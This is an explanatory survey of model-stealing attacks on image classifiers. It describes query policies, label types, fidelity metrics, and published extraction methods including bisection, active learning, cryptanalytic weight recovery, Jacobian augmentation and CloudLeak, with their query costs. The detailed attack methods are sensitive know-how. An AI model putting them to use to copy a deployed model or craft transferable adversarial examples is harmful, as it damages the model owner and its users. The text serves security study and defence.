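# Choosing the queries for copying a neural network: random samples, crafted inputs and the attacker's own unlabeled data

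## How a model is copied through its answers

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label for it, such as the name of a bird species. Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. A developer trains the network with a procedure that runs it on many labeled photographs and adjusts the parameters until the outputs match the labels. Collecting and labeling the photographs, computing time, and trial and error are all expensive, so companies tend to keep the finished network on their own servers and sell only its answers. A customer sends an input through an online interface, pays a small fee and gets a label back.

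Someone who sends a network enough inputs and keeps the answers can use them to train a second network to imitate the first without seeing its parameters. Researchers call this model stealing or model extraction. The deployed network is the victim model and the imitation is the copy, though names for the copy vary. In their survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) call it the "substitute model" and list eleven other names, including "surrogate", "knockoff" and "clone".

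The technique, known as distillation, has legitimate uses. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, which AI companies routinely do with their own models to get smaller and cheaper versions. An outsider can't see the model's parameters or original training data, as its owner can, but can choose the queries. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji, 2026) therefore treats copying as a problem of data acquisition, in which the attacker's training set depends on the query strategy, the distribution of the inputs and the budget.

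### The four steps

For the experiments in *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) built four victim models, one of which sorts photographs of birds into 200 species. The attacker does not know which photographs this model was trained on or how its layers are arranged, and need not know which species each of the 200 outputs stands for.

1. The attacker gathers a pool of unlabeled photographs. It may hold birds, or it may be a general collection such as ImageNet, a public set of over a million pictures of everyday objects and animals.
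2. The attacker chooses which photographs to send. Each one is a query, and the query budget, $B$, is the number the attacker may send. The rule that picks them is the query policy. The simplest policy draws photographs from the pool at random without repeating any. Others use the answers received so far to decide what to ask next, as in active learning, which picks inputs for labeling with the help of the model trained up to that point.
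3. The attacker records each answer beside its photograph. If $V$ is the victim, the result is a set of pairs $(x_1, V(x_1)), \dots, (x_B, V(x_B))$.
4. The attacker trains the copy on these pairs, often starting from a network that somebody else has already trained on public photographs.

As a consequence of the third step, even a photograph of a truck gets a species name, because all 200 of the victim's outputs are birds. The label is wrong for the truck, but it correctly records how the victim behaves, which is all that training the copy requires. In *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) call the result a "fake dataset" with "stolen labels", and they discard any genuine labels that came with the pictures.

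In the fourth step, training usually lowers a quantity known as the cross-entropy loss. For one photograph it is

$$L = -\sum_{k} p_k \log q_k ,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the victim gives to class $k$ and $q_k$ is the copy's probability for the same class. For a given answer from the victim, the loss is smallest when the copy's probabilities equal the victim's. Nothing in the formula requires the two networks to have the same internal design. They only need to accept the same kind of input and give outputs over the same classes.

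A query budget is the maximum number of queries an attacker can make, and a copy may stop improving well before the attacker reaches it. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a review of 47 papers on copying image classifiers, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) complain that authors use "query budget" and "number of queries" interchangeably, which makes it hard to tell how many queries an attack needed.

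### Hard and soft labels

How much the attacker learns from one query also depends on the form of the answer. A hard label is the top class alone: "sparrow". A soft label gives a probability for every class, perhaps 0.55 for sparrow, 0.40 for finch and the remaining 0.05 spread over the other species. Inside the network each class first gets a raw score $z_k$, or logit, and a standard function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

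$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

With a hard label, the attacker has to set $p_k$ to 1 for sparrow and 0 for everything else, so the loss above becomes $-\log q_{\text{sparrow}}$. The copy then has the same training target for this ambiguous photograph as for one that the victim labels sparrow with probability 0.99. The soft label shows that the photograph lies close to the decision boundary, the border in input space where the victim's answer changes from one class to another. An attacker with hard labels can find that boundary only by sending more photographs from around it.

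Other kinds of answer fall between these two. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish five levels of access: the top label, the top label with its score, the scores of the few most likely classes, the scores of all classes, and the raw logits. A richer answer gives the attacker more information per query, so two query policies are comparable only if the model returns the same kind of answer to both.

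### Accuracy and fidelity

There are two common ways to grade a copy. Let $C$ be the copy, and let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be test inputs with true labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$. Here $C(x_i)$ and $V(x_i)$ denote only the top class each model predicts, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[C(x_i) = y_i] \qquad \text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[C(x_i) = V(x_i)]$$

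Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the copy labels correctly. Fidelity, or agreement, is the share on which copy and victim give the same label, right or wrong. Suppose there are ten test photographs:

| Photographs | True species | Victim | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | sparrow | sparrow | sparrow |
| 8 | finch | sparrow | finch |
| 9 | wren | finch | wren |
| 10 | wren | sparrow | sparrow |

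The victim labels seven of the ten photographs correctly. The copy labels nine correctly, including photographs 8 and 9, which the victim gets wrong, so its accuracy is 90%. It agrees with the victim on the first seven photographs and on the wrong label for photograph 10, so its fidelity is 80%. A copy can be more accurate than the victim because, if the victim's mistake on a photograph is isolated, its other answers may well lead the copy to the true label.

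*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) adds a third quantity, joint accuracy, which is the share of inputs that both networks label correctly (70% here). The copy's accuracy is joint accuracy plus the share of inputs where it corrected the original's errors (two photographs here). Its fidelity is joint accuracy plus the share where it repeated those errors (one photograph). A photograph that the two networks mislabel in different ways counts toward neither accuracy nor fidelity.

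Another copy might repeat all three of the victim's mistakes, which would give it 100% fidelity but only 70% accuracy. Whether it is the better copy depends on what the attacker wants it for. Jagielski and colleagues point out that fidelity and accuracy are conflicting goals whenever the victim is imperfect.

Fidelity is convenient for the attacker because it can be measured on any inputs, using the victim's answers and no true labels. The result applies only to the inputs tested, so a copy that agrees with the victim on ordinary bird photographs may disagree with it on blurred or altered ones. Jagielski and colleagues call a copy functionally equivalent to the victim only if it gives the same answer on every possible input.

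Two copies with the same fidelity can still differ from each other. A copy that disagreed with the victim only on photographs 1 and 2 would also score 80%, but it would disagree with the copy in the table on four of the ten photographs. Baltz and colleagues trace this to the queries, because the recorded answers constrain the copy only in the part of the input space that the attacker has asked about, and many different networks fit those answers about equally well.

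### Where the queries come from

Researchers sort the attacker's inputs by how closely they resemble the victim's training data. For the bird classifier, a sparrow photograph from the collection the developer drew on is in-distribution data. A sparrow photograph from a birdwatcher's website is problem-domain data, because it shows the same kind of object but comes from another source. A photograph of a kitchen is unrelated data, which most papers call non-problem-domain data. Artificial data, such as a sparrow drawn by an image generator, comes from a program instead of a camera.

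The order runs roughly from attackers who know the most about the victim's data to those who know the least, but artificial data has no fixed place in it. Oliynyk and colleagues note in their 2023 survey that the value of artificial data depends on how the attacker made it. If the victim model classifies birds, a convincing synthetic image of a sparrow may be more useful than a real photo of a kitchen, while a grid of meaningless pixels may be less useful than either.

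If a developer trains the victim on half of a bird collection and the attacker queries it with the other half, surveys disagree on how to classify the attacker's data. The 2023 survey reserves the strongest class for the images that trained the victim. In their 2025 review, Oliynyk and colleagues also include unseen images from the same collection, reasonably arguing that these are far closer to the training data than pictures from elsewhere. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) does not make this distinction, because it has a single "problem domain" class for data from the same or a similar distribution.

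A general photograph collection will usually contain a few birds by accident. Some researchers delete the overlapping categories, while others keep them and report the size of the overlap. Calling an attack "data-free" can mean that the attacker used no real data at any stage, or only that no real data went into training the copy. Under the looser definition, the attacker may use an image generator that was trained on millions of real photographs.

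### Three meanings of "random"

The word "random" causes more trouble than any of these borders, because papers on model copying use it for three different things.

The first kind of query is noise. A program draws the value of every pixel from a probability distribution, and the result looks like television static.

Queries can also be unrelated photographs. *Copycat CNN* uses ordinary pictures from two public collections, ImageNet and Microsoft COCO, described in its title as "random non-labeled data". "Random" here means that the pictures can show anything.

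In the third meaning, the attacker draws at random from a pool that may be highly relevant. *Attackers Can Do Better*, by Oliynyk and colleagues, uses "random sample selection" to mean picking a random subset of an existing dataset, and one of the datasets it uses is the victim's own. Every query could then be an excellent picture of the right kind of object. This is the strict meaning of random sampling, which is drawing uniformly from a pool of real inputs, whatever the pool contains.

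The attacker decides what goes into the pool and how to pick from it, and the confusion comes from treating these as one decision. Orekondy and colleagues use one symbol for the distribution of images and another for the sampling strategy. They warn that a random strategy may waste queries by sending too many dog photographs to a bird classifier, but this can happen only if the pool contains dogs.

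Random queries to the bird classifier could be noise or photographs drawn from a large set of bird pictures. One team could therefore report that random queries are useless for copying it, and another that they work nearly as well as carefully chosen ones, and both could be right. A claim that a new method "beats random" means little until the reader knows what the random queries were. Even surveys can mislead on this. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* credits *Copycat CNN* with showing that "even random data" can work, which a reader who had not seen the original paper could easily take to mean noise.

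Comparisons between query sets can also be hard to interpret when the sets differ in size. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that the claim that random real data is enough rests partly on experiments that used far more queries with unrelated photographs than with photographs from the problem domain. A difference between the copies could then come from either the content of the pictures or their number.

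### What the attacker wants

Which queries are good ones depends on why somebody wants a copy, and the literature gives three main reasons.

One reason to copy a model is to avoid the cost of labels. Expert labels for thousands of birds or medical scans are expensive, and the victim model supplies substitutes for the price of a query. Jagielski and colleagues observe that this kind of attacker normally has unlabeled data already, because someone with nothing to classify has little reason to steal a classifier. The attacker wants the copy to be accurate on those data, and the victim's mistakes make that harder. A good query is a realistic input whose label will help the copy classify many similar inputs.

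An attacker may also copy a model to prepare further attacks. Because the attacker can inspect every parameter of the copy, it is convenient for building adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a model changes its answer, before trying them on the victim. These examples are likely to work on the victim only if the two networks change their answers in nearly the same places. Fidelity near the decision boundary therefore matters more than accuracy on typical photographs, and an unnatural picture right at the boundary may be an excellent query. Membership inference, in which the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the victim's training data, needs different inputs. Jagielski and colleagues argue that for this purpose the copy should match the victim on natural data, including outliers, and reproduce its confidence as well as its labels.

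The remaining reason is competition. A copy can support a rival service with lower fees or give a developer a cheap start on its own product. Anthropic says that competitors can use distillation to acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them independently. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), describe the same two advantages in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI developers. A competitor has no use for the victim's errors and may not care about most of what the victim can do, so good queries cover the tasks customers will pay for or the skills the competitor's own model lacks.

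## Simple classifiers, where chosen queries beat random ones by a known margin

Suppose the victim model takes a single number between 0 and 1 and outputs "high" if the number is at least some threshold $t$, and "low" otherwise. The attacker knows this form but not $t$. After any set of queries, $t$ must lie between the largest number labeled "low" and the smallest labeled "high", so the width of this gap limits how good the copy can be.

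If the attacker draws $n$ queries uniformly from the interval, the nearest query on each side of $t$ is about $1/n$ away on average, and the expected gap is about $2/n$. The exact value is

$$\frac{2 - t^{\,n+1} - (1-t)^{n+1}}{n+1},$$

where the two powers are negligible unless $t$ is very close to 0 or 1.

The attacker can instead use bisection, starting with a query of 0.5. If the answer is "high", $t$ is in the lower half and the next query is 0.25. If it is "low", the next query is 0.75. Each answer halves the gap, so $n$ queries leave a gap of $2^{-n}$.

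An attacker using random queries needs about 2,000 of them to reduce the gap to 0.001, since $2/n = 0.001$. Bisection needs 10, since $\log_2 1000 \approx 9.97$. For a gap of one millionth, random querying needs about 2 million queries and bisection needs 20.

Random queries are wasteful here because a query narrows the gap only if it lands inside it, and once the gap is 0.001 wide, only one query in a thousand does. Evenly spaced queries are not much better, since an attacker who fixes the grid in advance still needs 999 of them. Nearly all of the saving comes from choosing each query after seeing the previous answer.

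### Linear models and small networks

The saving also depends on hard labels. Suppose the victim instead returns a probability $p$ for "high", where $\log\frac{p}{1-p} = wx + b$. Queries at any two different points then give two linear equations, which the attacker can solve for $w$ and $b$, so choosing the points carefully saves no queries.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this algebra with random queries to copy logistic regression models, which give each of $d$ input features a weight, add a constant and turn the sum into a probability. Such a model has $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ queries are enough. The victims were small models of data such as census records and tumor measurements. Copying one took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the victims on every input tested. The paper also used random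 queries to copy a neural network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 parameters. The equations for this network have no closed-form solution, but a copy trained on its answers to 11,125 queries agreed with it on 99.96% of held-out records.

Tramèr and colleagues then hid the probabilities and compared three ways of spending a budget of hard labels:

- Uniform retraining sends random feature values and trains the copy on the answers.
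- Line-search retraining uses bisection to find inputs very close to the victim's decision boundary, then trains on those.
- Adaptive retraining begins with some uniform queries and a first copy. It then picks new inputs along the copy's own boundary, where the copy is least certain, sends them to the victim and retrains, for several rounds.

| Victim | Average queries, soft labels | Average queries, hard labels | Agreement, hard labels | Gain over uniform queries |
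|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 827 | over 99% | Clear for both methods |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 | 26,000 | over 99.9% | Clear for adaptive, none for line search |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | no soft labels | 2,050 | over 99% | Adaptive did best |
| Neural network, 20 hidden units | 5,410 | 108,200 | 99.2% | Little for either method |

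The advantage of chosen queries shrinks as models get more complex. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that line search failed on models with several classes because it had to split its queries among several boundaries. They expected to need many boundary points for neural networks, which have curved boundaries and more parameters. Neither method gained much on neural networks with the numbers of queries they tried.

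Copies of the multiclass models also agreed with the victims more often on real records than on random feature values, apparently because real records tend to lie far from the decision boundary. An attacker who cares only about real records therefore has less to gain from locating the boundary precisely.

Decision trees are the classifiers most similar to the threshold example, because each one is a series of threshold tests, such as whether a size is above 40. Tramèr and colleagues varied one feature at a time and bisected its range to find where the input moved from one leaf to another. They could tell the leaves apart because the online service BigML returned a confidence score with each label, and the score usually differed between leaves. They used 1,722 queries to make an exact copy of a 26-leaf tree that they had set up on the service themselves.

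### Copying as active learning

Active learning began as a way to save on human labelers. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, argue that copying a model is a form of active learning called query synthesis, where the learner may invent any input instead of choosing from a pool. A human labeler may not be able to make sense of invented inputs, but a deployed model will label anything in the right format.

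Their main observation is that an attacker can run a query-synthesis algorithm unchanged and let the victim supply the labels. If the algorithm can learn any function in some class to within an error $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, from $q(\varepsilon,\delta)$ labels, then $q(\varepsilon,\delta)$ queries are enough to copy any victim in that class.

They work this out for linear classifiers of the form $f_w(x) = \operatorname{sign}(\langle w, x\rangle)$, where $w$ is a list of $d$ weights scaled to length 1. For a learner with randomly drawn examples, the classic bound on the number of labels is

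$$O\!\left(\frac{d}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

In experiments, an algorithm by Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang needed roughly $2d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ invented queries. Cutting $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles this number, but it multiplies the leading term of the expression for random examples by 200. The comparison is not exact, because $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs that the copy gets wrong for random examples, and the distance $\lVert w - w^*\rVert_2$ between the copied weights and the true ones for invented queries.

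The logarithmic count depends on the strong assumptions that the victim is a linear classifier, that the attacker knows this, and that the victim will answer any input. Chandrasekaran and colleagues concede that the distance between the weights often has no direct relation to accuracy on real data. They also point out that active learning does not always save labels. Depending on the function to be learned, it can need from about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ to about $1/\varepsilon$ labels, and the upper figure is no better than learning from random examples.

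Where the assumptions hold, the attack needs few queries and costs little. Copying a 64-feature linear classifier of handwritten digits to within $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ took 900 queries, which would have cost nine cents at Amazon's prices. Copying a classifier of breast tumors took 400. An older bisection method by Lowd and Meek needed more than 900 queries for the tumor classifier and left an error of 0.16.

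Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tested two defenses. In one, the victim model returned the wrong answer at random 40% of the time, but an algorithm built to tolerate noise still copied the digit classifier with 36,546 queries.

Under the other defense, random queries worked better than chosen ones, the reverse of the usual result. The victim draws a slightly different $w$ for each query, so its answers near the boundary are almost random. The efficient algorithms failed because they save queries by concentrating them there. The successful attack sent uniformly random points, multiplied each one by its answer (+1 or −1) and added up the results, giving a vector that points approximately in the direction of $w$. This took up to 10,000 queries for an error of 0.1 and about 10 million for an error of 0.001.

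The evidence is weaker for curved boundaries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues changed adaptive retraining so that the search for uncertain inputs runs only on the copy and uses no queries. On four support vector machines, this took between 5 and 224 times fewer queries than the original version. But on three of the four, the copy was about 3 to 4 percentage points less accurate, so the comparison overstates the improvement. Copying a decision tree trained on census records took 244,188 queries without confidence scores, against 18,323 with the bisection method that uses them.

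### Recovering the exact weights

Recovering a network's parameters almost exactly is one kind of copying that requires well-placed queries. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) set out to do this in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* by treating the parameters like the secret key of a cipher. Their attack applies to networks of ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. If the result is positive, the unit outputs it and is "on"; otherwise the unit outputs 0 and is "off".

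A network with one hidden layer and a single output computes

$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x + b_j) + c .$$

Within a region where no unit switches on or off, $f$ is a linear function of $x$, and its slope is the sum of $a_j w_j over the units that are on. The attacker can learn only this sum from queries in that region, no matter how many it sends, and infinitely many sets of weights give the same sum.

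At a point where unit $j$ switches and no other unit does, the slope changes by $a_j w_j$. The attacker measures the slope on either side of the point and subtracts. The contributions of the other units cancel, which leaves the weights of unit $j$ up to a common factor. The attacker can then solve for the constant $b_j$, because $w_j \cdot x + b_j = 0$ at the switching point.

For each unit in the first layer, the switching points form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. A hyperplane has no volume, so a randomly drawn input almost never lies on it. To find a switching point, the attacker picks a random line segment in the input space and measures the slope of $f$ along it at both ends. If the slopes differ, at least one unit switches in between, and bisection locates a switching point. This is the same threshold search as before, with a change of slope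 instead of a change of label.

Once the attacker has the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input and move on to the next layer. But the change in slope does not show whether a unit's weights are $w_j$ or $-w_j$. In the general case, Carlini and colleagues tried every combination of signs in a layer. This needs few extra queries, but computing time grows exponentially with the layer's width.

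| Units per layer, input first | Parameters | Queries | Largest error in any weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 66,000 | $2^{-36}$ |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | $2^{-27}$ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | $2^{-40}$ |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 602,000 | $2^{-30}$ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | $2^{-29}$ |

These networks are tiny, and the attacks used many queries, from 24 to more than 300 per parameter. Tramèr and colleagues needed only about five soft-label queries per parameter, using noise, to reach 99.9% agreement with their small networks. The extra queries make the recovered weights more precise. On the largest network in the table, an earlier method by Jagielski and colleagues took 1.2 million queries, but some of the weights it recovered were off by nearly 0.3.

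The 2020 attack also needs ideal conditions, in which the attacker knows the network's architecture, can send arbitrary inputs and receives the raw output, computed in 64-bit arithmetic. Carlini and colleagues wrote that returning only the top label would easily defeat the attack.

Later work has removed some of these restrictions. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports that the original method works in practice only on very shallow networks. It presents the first complete extraction in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows as a power of the network's size instead of exponentially.

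Returning only hard labels is no longer a complete defense. An attacker who gets only labels cannot measure slopes but can trace the decision boundary, which is flat until a unit switches and then bends. A useful query must therefore lie on both the decision boundary and a unit's switching surface, which is a smaller target than the switching surface alone. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) gives a method based on such points, but its tests of the sign-recovery step on trained networks used knowledge of the victim's weights.

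Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, carried out the whole attack using only labels. They attacked networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units that classify small images of digits and clothing. For each six-layer network, they collected 400,000 of the double points, each of which takes many queries to find. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of test inputs, but those inputs were noise, so the figure does not measure how well the copies do on images.

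*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the attack's computation by several orders of magnitude and extends the attack to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, the type commonly used for images. However, according to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), a single unit that is almost always on can block the attack, and catching such a unit as it switches off gets exponentially harder in deeper networks. The attack also depends on numerical precision, because the attacker has to detect tiny differences between answers to nearly identical inputs. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) concludes that these attacks do not apply to the larger convolutional networks it studies, which compute with 16-bit numbers.

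### Why the saving does not carry over to photographs

A deep classifier of natural images differs from the threshold model in three ways, starting with the shape of the boundary. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. If the victim gives hard labels, bisection between two photographs with different labels finds one boundary point in perhaps 20 queries. Even a linear classifier, which has a single flat boundary, would require about as many points as there are input numbers, or about 3 million queries. The boundary of a deep ReLU network consists of a great many flat pieces at different angles, and a point on one piece reveals little about the others. Bisection still finds each point quickly, but the attacker needs far too many points.

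An attacker copying a deep network also lacks a list of candidates to eliminate, and often does not even know the victim's architecture. Bisection halves the gap because the attacker knows which thresholds are still possible and can pick the query that splits them evenly. Chandrasekaran and colleagues say that working out how a query narrows the possibilities for a deep network is very complicated, and they leave it to future work. They add that queries chosen to train one type of model are biased toward that type and can cause problems if the attacker reuses the answers to train another.

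Finally, most of an image classifier's input space is irrelevant to an attacker who wants an accurate copy. Every number between 0 and 1 is a legitimate input in the threshold example, but photographs make up a tiny share of all possible pixel grids. The image halfway between a photograph of a sparrow and one of a finch is a double exposure, and a boundary point found there, however precise, may have little bearing on how the victim labels real birds. Active learning for deep networks can avoid this problem by choosing queries from a pool of real photographs, but it has no comparable guarantee of a logarithmic saving.

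## Adversarial examples as queries

An attacker can also search for the boundary by shifting each pixel of one real image slightly, rather than blending two photographs, so that the result stays close to an input the victim might normally receive. The standard methods for making adversarial examples choose these shifts using a gradient, which measures how strongly each pixel affects a network's output. The attacker can't compute the victim's gradient directly without its parameters, but can compute the gradient of a half-trained copy and use that to choose the next queries.

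### Jacobian-based augmentation

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of this kind that later papers use as a baseline. The attacker in this setting gets only hard labels and has no large collection of images.

1. The attacker collects a few clean images, or seeds, such as ten pictures of each digit from 0 to 9.
2. The attacker sends the seeds to the victim and trains a first copy on the labels.
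3. For each image in the set, the attacker works out whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the copy's score for the label that the victim gave. Every pixel then moves by one small step in the direction of that sign.
4. The attacker sends the new images to the victim, adds them to the set, trains the copy again and returns to step 3.

If $S_\rho$ is the set after $\rho$ rounds, the next set is

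$$S_{\rho+1} = \{\,x + \lambda \cdot \operatorname{sgn}\big(J(x)[V(x)]\big) : x \in S_\rho\,\} \cup S_\rho .$$

Here $J(x)$ is the copy's Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each input value, and $[V(x)]$ selects the row for the victim's label. The step size $\lambda$ was 0.1 on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. A gray pixel at 0.5 therefore moves to 0.6 if brightening it raises the copy's score for the label, and to 0.4 if brightening it lowers the score.

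Taken literally, the formula makes the copy more confident in the label, which usually means moving the input away from the boundary. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes the same method with the gradient of the loss, which has the opposite sign. Each step then lowers the label's score and moves the input toward another class, as in the fast gradient sign method, a standard way to make adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues found that reversing the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds gave a better copy, so in practice the queries can move in either direction.

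Each image stays in the set and produces one new image, so the set doubles every round. Six rounds turn 100 real seed images into $100 \times 2^6 = 6{,}400$ images. The attacker keeps the old labels, so each image needs only one query, for a total of 6,400.

The attacker can slow the growth by doubling the set only for the first $\sigma$ rounds and then altering just $\kappa$ randomly chosen images per round. With $n$ seeds and $\rho$ rounds, this reduces the total number of queries from $n \cdot 2^{\rho}$ to $n \cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa(\rho - \sigma)$. For example, 100 seeds with three rounds of doubling and three rounds of 400 images require 2,000 queries instead of 6,400.

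Papernot and colleagues tried the full version on a digit classifier they had trained through the online service MetaMind, using 50,000 images from the public MNIST collection. The classifier's accuracy was 94.97%. One set of seeds was 150 MNIST images that were not in its training data, and the other was 100 digits the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad.

| Round | Set size, MNIST seeds | Accuracy of copy | Set size, hand-drawn seeds | Accuracy of copy |
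|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 24.9% | 100 | 18.7% |
| 2 | 600 | 65.4% | 400 | 29.8% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 80.4% | 1,600 | 40.6% |
| 6 | 9,600 | 81.2% | 6,400 | 67.0% |

These copies classify digits poorly, but Papernot and colleagues wanted adversarial examples that transfer, not an accurate copy. An image altered to fool the copy transfers if it also fools the victim. When they used the better copy to alter 10,000 test digits, the victim mislabeled 84.24% of the altered images. The copy built from hand-drawn digits was 14 percentage points less accurate, but its examples still fooled the victim 78.72% of the time.

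On a traffic sign classifier, a copy with 60% accuracy produced adversarial examples that transferred at least as well as those from copies with 71% accuracy. The researchers concluded that accuracy and transfer are not strongly correlated. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't measure how well the method produces transferable examples, which is what it was designed to do, and success at transfer is weak evidence that the method copies a model well.

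The paper also does not establish how much the gradient contributes. Papernot and colleagues found that the copies learned nothing useful from Gaussian noise queries, but did not test several thousand ordinary digits, which would be a more demanding comparison.

### Altered images against more real ones

Juuti and colleagues measured how well real images alone work as queries. Their victims were a digit classifier with about 98% accuracy and a classifier of 43 kinds of traffic sign with about 95%. They trained both the victims and the copies from scratch. They averaged fidelity over the classes, so rare signs count as much as common ones.

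With 50 real images per class and no altered ones, the copy reached 93% fidelity on digits after 500 queries and 47% on signs after 2,150. Juuti and colleagues then gave the attacker only ten real images per class and let it grow the set to more than 100,000 queries, using five methods of altering images. In the table, targeted transfer is the share of adversarial examples that the victim puts in the wrong class the attacker chose.

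| Way of altering images | Digits, fidelity | Digits, targeted transfer | Signs, fidelity | Signs, targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step away from the current class | 96.0% | 28.3% | 39.6% | 59.3% |
| Several smaller steps away from it | 95.9% | 27.7% | 45.2% | 51.8% |
| One step toward a random class | 96.8% | 32.9% | 26.1% | 59.5% |
| Several smaller steps toward a random class | 96.7% | 32.6% | 50.8% | 76.3% |
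| Random change of brightness or color | 88.9% | 6.4% | 63.9% | 9.5% |

The top row shows the rule from Papernot and colleagues. On signs, its 110,800 queries produced a worse copy than 2,150 real photographs did. On digits, it beat 500 real images by only 3 percentage points, using about 200 times as many queries. Juuti and colleagues conclude that synthetic queries improve fidelity considerably but are less efficient than natural ones. Synthetic queries matter most to an attacker who cannot get more real images. Ten digits per class gave 82.9% fidelity without any altered images, and adding the synthetic queries raised that figure.

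One reason for the low efficiency is that stepping away from the current class tends to lead to the nearest other class every time. If the copy has barely changed since the last round, the new images are very close to the old ones and the victim's answers add little information. Aiming at a random class spreads the queries out. This helped on signs when the attacker took several small steps, but a single large step gave lower fidelity than the 32.0% from the seeds alone.

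Random color changes, in the bottom row of the table, use no gradient and do not seek the boundary. They nevertheless gave the most faithful copy of the sign classifier, though also the worst one for building targeted attacks. Juuti and colleagues suspect that the color changes helped because the photographs of signs differ greatly in contrast, and the attacker's seeds covered little of that range. Imitating ordinary variation was more useful than approaching the boundary for matching the classifier on ordinary photographs, but far less useful for producing attacks that transfer to it.

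Boundary points are of little use when they lie far from real images. The line search of Tramèr and colleagues finds boundary points between inputs made of noise, and after more than 100,000 queries its copies had 6.3% fidelity on digits and 0.2% on signs. When the test inputs were noise, however, it gave the best agreement of all the methods in one comparison on digits.

How the attacker trains the copy can matter as much as the queries. With the short, fixed training schedule of Papernot and colleagues, fidelity on signs was 16.9%. Juuti and colleagues used the same rule for making queries but searched for better training settings, and got 39.6%. Readers may therefore learn little about the queries by comparing two published attacks that also differ in their training settings.

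### CloudLeak and examples near the boundary

In *CloudLeak*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2020) used adversarial queries to make accurate copies of image classifiers on commercial services, including some they had trained there themselves. Each copy began as a pre-trained public network. For each batch of queries, the attacker took real images related to the victim's task, used the current copy to alter them, sent them to the victim and retrained the copy's last layers on the answers. The comparison group used randomly sampled, unaltered images.

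As with simple classifiers, they expected queries near the boundary to be the most informative, so they wanted images about which the classifier is barely certain. Their own method, FeatureFool, uses a source image $x$ and a guide image $g$ from another class, and looks for an altered image $x'$ that minimizes

$$d(x', x) + \lambda \max\big(D(\phi(x'), \phi(g)) - D(\phi(x'), \phi(x)) + M,\; 0\big).$$

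The first term keeps the altered image visually close to its source. The second term compares images using $\phi$, the network's internal description of an image at one layer, and $D$, the distance between two descriptions. It reaches zero once the altered image's description is closer to the guide's than to the source's by a margin $M$. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms, and $M$ controls how far the image moves toward the other class.

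The table gives the accuracy of the copy with clean random queries, followed by its accuracy with FeatureFool queries.

| Victim's task and three budgets | Victim's accuracy | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (430; 1,290; 2,150) | 77.9% | 10.2%, 16.0% | 45.3%, 66.9% | 70.0%, 76.1% |
| Flowers (510; 1,530; 2,550) | 90.7% | 26.3%, 31.9% | 64.0%, 72.4% | 79.2%, 88.1% |
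| Offensive images (500; 1,000; 1,500) | 92.1% | 65.1%, 76.2% | 72.3%, 87.1% | 76.1%, 91.6% |
| Facial emotions (680; 1,360; 2,000) | 72.1% | 26.1%, 44.0% | 43.1%, 65.3% | 58.1%, 70.8% |

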